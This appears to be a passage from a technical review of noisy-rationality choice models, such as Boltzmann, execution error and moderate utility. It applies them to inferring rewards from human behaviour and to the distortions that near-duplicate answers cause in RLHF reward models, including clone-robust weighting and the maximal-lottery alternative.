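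The models' predictions differ sharply when a good option lies close to a disastrous one. Suppose the half-metre gap has value 2, the three metres of floor have value 1, and the half metre of wall and table edge beside the gap has value −10. At $\beta = 1$ the Boltzmann model predicts that the walker takes the gap only 31 per cent of the time, because the floor is six times as wide, and collides about twice in a million walks. If she instead chooses well but her feet stray with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 10 cm, she always aims for the middle of the gap, gets through on 98.8 per cent of walks and collides on the other 1.2 per cent.

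A Boltzmann observer who sees that many collisions has to give a collision a reward of about −1.2, instead of −10, to explain the rate, even if he already knows the value of the gap and the floor. He wrongly concludes that she hardly minds walking into furniture.

A careful person also allows for her own slips by choosing the aim with the highest expected reward, averaged over where she might land. In this example, she aims for the gap when $\tau$ is below about 14 cm and for the floor when it is above. Width matters here because a wide region leaves room for error, not because it contains more options. An observer who ignores slips will mistake her safety margin for a preference for open space.

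This model makes reward inference easier because it needs no integral over the menu. The program finds the best aim for each candidate reward and measures how far from it the person landed. An experimenter can estimate $\tau$ separately by asking the person to hit a marked target many times. But on its own, the model handles mistakes about where to aim as badly as perfect rationality does. If the walker goes right because she is reading her phone, she ends up two metres, or 20 standard deviations, from where she should be, and the program all but rules out the true reward.

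A sensible combined model has the person choose an aim by Boltzmann or LESS and then adds the slip. Slips alone can also produce the Boltzmann formula. Matějka and McKay mention that economists have derived it for an agent who makes an effort to steady a trembling hand. But the usual version of that derivation assumes that an unsteady hand is equally likely to land on any option, whereas a person who misses a cup usually misses by a few centimetres.

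### Similar options are easier to compare

Tversky and Russo (1969) showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67 per cent against the one with a different shape. The Boltzmann model gives the same probability for both pairs because the difference in area is the same. LESS does too, because it matches Boltzmann on any two-option menu.

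He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, use this result to illustrate a formula that Halff proposed in 1976:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F\left(\frac{u(i)-u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the value of an option, $d$ is a distance between options, and $F$ is an increasing function with $F(-x) = 1 - F(x)$. The further apart two options are, the harder they are to compare and the closer the choice probability is to one half. If $F$ is the logistic curve, the rectangle data imply that the differently shaped rectangle is 2.4 times as far away as the similar one.

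The model has one testable consequence, moderate transitivity. For example, if a person picks $i$ over $j$ 60 per cent of the time and $j$ over $k$ 80 per cent of the time, she must pick $i$ over $k$ more than 60 per cent of the time. He and Natenzon prove that the formula fits a finite set of pairwise choices if and only if the choices satisfy this condition. The Boltzmann model implies a stronger condition, under which she must pick $i$ over $k$ at least 80 per cent of the time.

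Data often fall in between. Female túngara frogs chose one male's call over a second 63 per cent of the time, and the second over a third 84 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model then predicts that they would choose the first over the third 90 per cent of the time, but they did so only 69 per cent. The condition is still restrictive, because with five options it permits fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of choice probabilities that a consistent ranking of the options alone would permit.

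Similarity can affect choice in two ways, and a person can show either effect without the other. Similar options can act as duplicates, so that a new path takes its share mainly from its neighbours. They can also be easier to compare, which affects choices even when only two options are available. LESS captures only the duplication effect. Nested logit captures both, since it treats members of a group as partial duplicates and also makes the person more decisive between them. The attribute rule of Gul and colleagues handles duplicates correctly, but it can produce pairwise choices that violate even the weakest form of transitivity, so it falls outside the moderate utility model.

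Robots that infer rewards from pairwise questions will get distorted estimates if they ignore how easy the options are to compare. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann observer of the inmates would infer that the same difference in area is worth 1.73 in one pair and 0.71 in the other. A robot that asks about similar paths will overestimate how much their differences matter, relative to one that asks about dissimilar paths.

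For options with measurable features, He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, make the value linear and take the distance from a matrix $\Sigma$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = F\left(\frac{\theta\cdot(x-y)}{\sqrt{(x-y)^\top\Sigma\,(x-y)}}\right).$$

Pairwise choices determine $\Sigma$ up to a few scaling constants, so a modeller can learn from them which features make options hard to compare. It is an open question whether people group together options they find easy to compare, so this distance may not be suitable for LESS.

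The formula gives implausible results for very similar options. Shrinking every difference between two options by the same factor leaves the probability unchanged, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. A walker who prefers a 6-metre path to a 7-metre one 80 per cent of the time must therefore prefer it equally often to a 6.01-metre path with the same other features, even though people can't see such a small difference. Empirical researchers often add an independent error to each option's value, which makes tiny differences hard to detect, but on a continuum this reintroduces the problem that independent shocks have no maximum.

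To extend the model beyond pairs, He and Natenzon combine it with random weights. On each occasion, the person draws a new weight vector from a distribution with elliptical contours and takes the option that is best under those weights. Options with identical features always tie, so duplicates count as one option. But when rewards are linear, she chooses only options at the edge of the menu. For example, if the walker's four paths are at −1, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 metres, only position matters to her, and her taste for it is equally likely to be positive or negative, she takes the path at −1 half the time and the path at 1.3 the other half. She never takes the two in between, however close they are to the one at 1.3.

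### Modelling a person's policies and skills

A Boltzmann model treats each deviation from the best option as a fresh accident, but people often deviate in the same way every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, therefore apply the formula to policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how a person acts in every situation:

$$P(\pi) \propto p_0(\pi)\,e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

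Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward and $p_0$ is a base measure over policies. The observer uses this distribution as a prior and updates it while watching a single episode.

Suppose the walker passes the same table many times, and both sides are equally good. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts a 50 per cent chance of going right on every trip, whatever she has done before. If every tendency from "always left" to "always right" is equally likely under the prior, the predicted chance rises to 67 per cent after one trip to the right and to 92 per cent after ten in a row.

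Laidlaw and Dragan report that their model predicts people's behaviour and collaborates with them as well as models that imitate large amounts of human data, while using far less data. Their result doesn't cover inferring a reward, which is harder because a persistent lean to the right could be a habit or a preference, and the observer has to decide how much of it to attribute to each. The base measure also still matters, because if the prior spreads policies evenly over the menu's paths, listing three right-hand paths makes right-leaning policies more common before the observer has seen anything. Lerner lets $\beta$ vary with the state but keeps the ordinary Boltzmann formula within each state, so the model treats near-duplicates in the usual way.

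Cundy and Filan instead model how people plan. They suppose that a person chooses among single steps and familiar skills, such as driving to the station. She picks skills by the Boltzmann rule and is more reliable at carrying them out than at picking them. The observer sees only the steps, so he adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of skills that could have produced them.

In one test, a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid knew how to reach certain landmarks and sometimes went via one of them even when a direct route was shorter. The observer considered about 6.7 million possible rewards. Inference that allowed for skills stayed accurate where the ordinary Bayesian method failed. It was also much better at predicting which article players were heading for in records of Wikispeedia, a game where people follow links to reach a target Wikipedia article. It was still better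 when the observer had only a vague idea of the player's skills.

The number of skill sequences is the main obstacle. If a driver can reach each of $m$ landmarks directly from $n$ other places, up to $n^m$ sequences fit one observed trip. With five landmarks and ten places, that is 100,000 sequences. Near-duplicates are also a problem again, because two skills that produce almost the same movement each get a full share of the probability. If a modeller lists "go right" and "go right, keeping close to the table" as separate skills, the model gives a higher probability to the walker going right.

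### What each model needs

| Model | Data needed | Near-duplicates | Computation | Fit for reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Behaviour that shows the habit apart from the reward | Harmless if they share one habit | Same as Boltzmann | Good when the habit is measurable |
| Rational inattention | How rewards vary, and what the person believed beforehand | Exact copies change nothing | A search for every candidate reward | Poor outside small problems |
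| Continuous logit or Gumbel process | A base measure | Count in full | Same as Boltzmann | Good only if each option is a separate chance |
| Shared shocks or continuous cross-nested logit | Choices from several menus, to fit the window | Share their shocks | Nested integrals or maximisations | Good for one or two dimensions, such as time |
| Execution error | Repeated attempts at a known target | Do not affect the aim | One search per candidate, no normaliser | Good for precise movements, if combined with a choice model |
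| Moderate utility | Many pairwise choices | No prediction, as it covers only pairs | Very cheap | Good for comparisons, unsuitable for demonstrations |
| Random weights | Pairwise choices or larger menus | Exact copies count once | One search per draw of the weights | Limited, as it predicts only options at the edge |
| Policy distribution | Candidate rewards and a record of the person's actions | Depend on the prior over policies | Heavy | Untested, as its results concern prediction |
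| Skills | A rough list of the person's skills | Duplicate skills count in full | Grows exponentially | Good in small worlds |

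## Near-duplicate answers in preference data for language models

Developers of language models also use the Boltzmann formula to infer rewards, and many of the answers a model can give are near-duplicates, as are many of the paths across a room. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these picks to assign each answer a numerical reward. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

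The reward model assumes that an annotator picks answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$, known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Near-duplicates are common because a language model's answers cluster around a few ideas and styles, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how feedback methods combine the views of people who disagree. One answer can appear in many wordings, with its points reordered or a few sentences added. The number of these wordings in a dataset depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers as well as on what people like.

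### Ten paraphrases and one other answer

Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann policy gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get about 91 per cent and the distinct answer about 9 per cent. Together, the paraphrases get the same bonus of $\ln(10)/\beta$ as ten listings of one path.

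If all eleven answers are equally good, users lose only variety. They lose more when the distinct answer is better. If its reward is 1 higher than the others and $\beta$ is 1, the policy produces it with probability $e/(e+10)$, or 21 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if the paraphrases counted as one answer. Nested logit, with the paraphrases in one group, would remove most of this error.

RLHF does not usually start from an even weighting of answers, because training penalises the language model for moving away from the base model it started as. Halpern and colleagues give the best policy under this penalty as

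$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

so the base model's own probabilities act as the base measure. If the base model produces some paraphrase half the time and the distinct answer the other half, equal rewards leave that split unchanged, however many paraphrases there are. The figure of 91 per cent applies when every wording has the same starting weight, for example when a program picks from a list of candidates.

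### How duplicates affect comparisons of two answers

When an annotator sees only two answers, a paraphrase elsewhere in the dataset cannot reduce the probability that the annotator chooses either of them. If all annotators shared one reward function and followed the Bradley–Terry model, a flexible enough reward model would recover that function from enough data, whichever pairs the developers had chosen, and duplicates would only waste the annotators' time.

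However, annotators often disagree, so a single reward function may not fit all the pairs. The fitted rewards are then a compromise, influenced more by answers that appear more often.

Suppose a student asks for help with a maths problem, and the candidate answers are a one-line solution, a worked solution and a long lecture. Seventy per cent of annotators like short answers, so they rank the one-line solution first and the lecture last. The other 30 per cent want an explanation, so they rank the worked solution first, the lecture second and the one-line solution last. Annotators always follow these rankings and compare every pair equally often. The developers then add a second lecture that differs from the first by a few words.

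| Answer | Average win rate, one lecture | Average win rate, two lectures | Fitted reward, one lecture | Fitted reward, two lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line solution | 63.3% | 65.0% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| Worked solution | 60.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Each lecture | 26.7% | 32.5% | −1.66 | −1.87 |

(The average win rate counts an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. The rewards are relative to the worked solution.)

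With one lecture among the answers, the reward model ranks the one-line solution first. Adding a second lecture moves the worked solution into first place, although the annotators' preferences are unchanged and 70 per cent still prefer the one-line solution to the worked one. The second lecture helps the worked solution because every annotator prefers the worked solution to a lecture, while only 70 per cent prefer the one-line solution to a lecture. Duplicates on a large menu take probability from the other options, but here they help whichever answer beats them most often. Someone who wanted the worked solution to rank first could therefore add more lectures.

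Halpern and colleagues warn that later training can magnify small errors in the reward. If the base model gives both solutions equally often and $\beta$ is 10, adding the lecture changes the policy's odds from about 5 to 1 in favour of the one-line solution to about 14 to 1 against it.

The fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate because of a condition that holds where the likelihood is greatest. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $m$ answers, every answer $x$ satisfies

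$$\frac1m\sum_y \sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) = \frac1m\sum_y P(x\succ y).$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts, and the right-hand side is the average win rate in the data. The left-hand side increases with $r(x)$, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The equation makes reward learning equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. The winner under this rule can depend on how many similar candidates run.

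Duplicates can also cause trouble when annotators agree, if the reward model is too simple. Suppose it can only reward or penalise length, and every annotator prefers a medium answer to a short or a long one but is indifferent between those two. With one answer of each length, the preference for medium over short favours rewarding length, the preference for medium over long favours penalising it, and the two cancel. A copy of the long answer adds another comparison in favour of penalising length, so the model ranks the short answer above the medium one, contrary to every annotator's preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that any reward model linear in fixed features can make this kind of mistake, even with complete data on everyone's preferences.

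### What it means to be robust to clones

Voting theorists call near-duplicate candidates clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt the idea to reward learning. They represent each answer as a vector, such as one a language model computes from the text, and measure how different two answers are by the distance between their vectors.

A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a new answer within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$ and gives the two similar answers rewards within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the whole population, so it ignores sampling error. It is stricter than the corresponding rule for elections, which protects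 the winner but not the candidates' scores.

The standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, fails this test. It minimises

$$-\sum_{x_1,x_2} p(x_1\succ x_2)\,\ln\sigma\bigl(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2,$$

where $p(x_1\succ x_2)$ is the share of comparisons that $x_1$ won, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the rewards finite.

Procaccia and colleagues' proof uses three answers and three groups of annotators. Forty per cent of the annotators rank the answers a, b, c. Another 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. Everyone values their first choice at $\ln 100$, their second at $\ln 10$ and their last at 0. The Borda scores of a, b and c are 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. Adding an exact copy of c raises them to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91, so b overtakes a.

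According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only which answer in each pair the majority prefers. This does not solve the problem. In this population, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so each answer wins one comparison. Once c has a copy, b wins two comparisons and the others still win one each. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to merge them.

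### Weighting answers by how much space they represent

Procaccia and colleagues propose to count each answer according to how unusual it is. Let $S$ be the space of all possible answers. The weight of a sampled answer $y$ is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other sampled answer:

$$w(y) = \frac{\text{volume of the part of } S \text{ whose nearest sampled answer is } y}{\text{volume of } S}.$$

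Volume at points with several nearest answers is divided evenly among those answers. For example, let $S$ be a square with sides of length one and answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes their weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. The two similar answers together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone.

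The weighted estimator minimises

$$-\sum_{x_1,x_2} w(x_1)\,w(x_2)\,p(x_1\succ x_2)\,\ln\sigma\bigl(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

At the minimum, the rewards satisfy a weighted version of Zermelo's equation:

$$\sum_y w(y)\,p(x\succ y) = \lambda\,r(x) + \sum_y w(y)\,\sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr).$$

An answer's own weight cancels out of its equation, so a low weight does not mean a low reward. The weights determine how much each answer counts as an opponent of the others. Two near-identical lectures are practically the same opponent, and together they weigh roughly as much as one. In the student's example, if their weights add up to exactly one lecture's weight, the one-line solution regains its lead.

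Procaccia and colleagues also show that the weighted objective approximates the one they would minimise if annotators had compared every possible answer in $S$. The approximation uses the nearest sampled answer in place of each unseen one. If all the sampled answers have equal weights and $\lambda$ is on the same scale in both methods, the weighted and standard methods give the same rewards.

### What the weighted estimator assumes

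The proof that this method is robust to approximate clones assumes that each annotator's reward is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rewards of two answers differ by at most a constant $K$ times the distance between them. This is reasonable when two answers differ only by a synonym. But inserting the word "not" may barely change an answer's vector and still ruin the answer. $K$ would then have to be very large, so the guarantee would cover only nearly identical answers.

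The proof also requires many comparisons between every pair of answers, but developers often generate new answers for each comparison, so most answers appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping answers into clusters and comparing the clusters, although this brings back the problem of deciding which answers belong together.

The ranking also depends on the choice of $S$. In the student's example with a single lecture, the weighted method ranks the worked solution first whenever the lecture represents more than 40 per cent of the space. A developer could cause this without adding any data by including many unlikely, long-winded answers in $S$. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that the guarantee depends on the vectors, the distance and the space, all of which the developer has to specify, so the developer again faces the problem of choosing a base measure.

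Even a method that handles clones perfectly may not recover what annotators want on average. Suppose everyone values answer b 0.69 more than answer a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose answer a one time in three. They choose it equally often if half of them value b 4.61 more and the other half value a 0.65 more, but the average gap in favour of b is then 1.98. Procaccia and colleagues use populations of this kind to prove that, for any method, the error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited comparisons.

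### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions focusing on food, art or romance. It also simulated three groups of annotators, with the same proportions and cyclic preferences as in the proof and with romance, art and food in place of a, b and c. One group, 40 per cent of the simulated annotators, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and was very uninterested in food.

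Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. One drew its descriptions equally from the three topics. The other added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food or restaurants from a third to a half. The researchers turned each description into a vector of 1,500 numbers, trained small neural networks on these vectors and averaged the results over 20 runs.

The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original dataset and art the highest on the dataset with restaurants. The weighted method kept each topic's reward roughly the same on both datasets. The Borda calculation predicts the standard method's reversal, so the experiment shows that the effect also occurs when answers are real text and annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The experiment had no human participants. The researchers chose preferences that would produce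 the effect, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment does not show how often the effect occurs.

The success of the weights is harder to interpret. The researchers let $S$ be a cube with sides of length one and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in it. A typical point in a 1,500-dimensional cube is about 22 units from the origin. The answers are all within two units of the origin, because the original vectors have length one and the processing only centres and rotates them. The answer nearest to a random point is therefore usually the one that extends furthest towards the cube, which has little to do with how many other answers are close to it. The researchers acknowledge that the cube may contain many unreasonable answers. They repeated the experiment with a space closer to the observed answers, and romance again came first on both datasets.

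### How the weights compare with LESS

LESS and the weighted estimator both reduce the influence of crowded regions. LESS does this by changing the model of how people choose, on the theory that they group similar options. The weighted estimator still models every annotator as an ordinary Bradley–Terry chooser but changes how much each comparison counts. An experiment on people could show that LESS is wrong, whereas the choice of weights is a judgement about which answers should matter.

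LESS and the weights therefore solve different problems. LESS makes no difference to pairwise comparisons, because the densities cancel. The weights change only the rewards, so they cannot stop a Boltzmann policy from giving ten equally good paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability.

The two methods weight answers similarly in large samples, though. The volume of feature space closest to an answer is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers around it, as is the factor $1/D$ in LESS, so both methods give roughly equal weight to equal volumes of feature space. LESS needs a bandwidth, while the weighted estimator needs the boundaries of $S$. LESS also gives two close neighbours nearly equal densities, while the weighted estimator can divide their joint weight very unevenly, as in the square, where it gave them weights of 0.025 and 0.395.

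### Comparisons of three or more answers

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had already warned about near-duplicates. Its model has two types of message and two types of person, and each person gets a reward of 1 from one type of message and 0 from the other. The main results concern annotators who choose among more than two answers. One case has one answer from the language model GPT-3.5 and three from its successor, GPT-4.

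Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and pick one of its three answers at random, while the other 40 per cent pick the GPT-3.5 answer. Each GPT-4 answer is then chosen 20 per cent of the time. A reward model that assumes IIA would rate the GPT-3.5 answer as twice as desirable as each GPT-4 answer, although most annotators prefer GPT-4's style. Training a language model on that reward would push it towards the less popular style.

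With one answer of each type, the GPT-4 answer wins 60 per cent of the time and the reward model ranks the two correctly. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is "not pronounced" in pairwise data. Pitis cites their paper for the broader claim that Bradley–Terry reward models misrank answers when one category has many near-duplicates. For pairwise data, the work of Procaccia and colleagues supports that claim better.

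*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related failure in simulation. When the options were R and B, an RLHF-trained policy chose B, the majority's favourite, almost every time. With G added as a third option, the policy chose R almost every time. This is possible because the Boltzmann formula satisfies IIA only for fixed rewards, and adding an option to the data changes the fitted rewards.

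As an alternative, the researchers tested a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers rather than a set of individual rewards. No other distribution beats it on average when one draws an answer from each and asks which the population prefers. In the simulation, it gave B a probability close to one with or without G. In the student's example, it always picks the one-line solution, however many lectures there are, because 70 per cent of annotators prefer that solution to each alternative.

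Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones do not affect a maximal lottery, but approximate clones can, however close they are. For instance, if 50.1 per cent of annotators prefer a new wording of the one-line solution to the old one, and otherwise treat the two alike, all the probability moves to the new wording. This does little harm to users, who get practically the same answer, but the lottery fails a test that compares the probability of each wording.

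### Reward models that account for similarity

Pitis wrote in July 2026 that training RLHF systems with nested or cross-nested logit was, to the best of Pitis's knowledge, still an open direction. Recent work has changed other parts of the choice model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own rationality coefficient,

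$$\beta = \sigma\bigl(k(\theta - D_f)\bigr),$$

where $D_f$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ and the steepness $k$ determine how quickly suspect comparisons lose influence. This method does not correct for similarity, because an unbiased comparison counts just as much when the dataset contains a hundred paraphrases of its answers.

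Nested logit would help with choices from long lists and with comparisons of three or more answers. In the GPT example, grouping the three GPT-4 answers would account for each winning only 20 per cent of the time. But nested logit would not fix ordinary pairwise data. For two answers from different groups, it gives the Bradley–Terry probability, and for two from the same group it only raises $\beta$. If the two lectures in the student's example form one group, the fitted rewards do not change, and the worked solution still ranks first. A developer with pairwise data would also have to reweight the comparisons or collect a more balanced set of answers.
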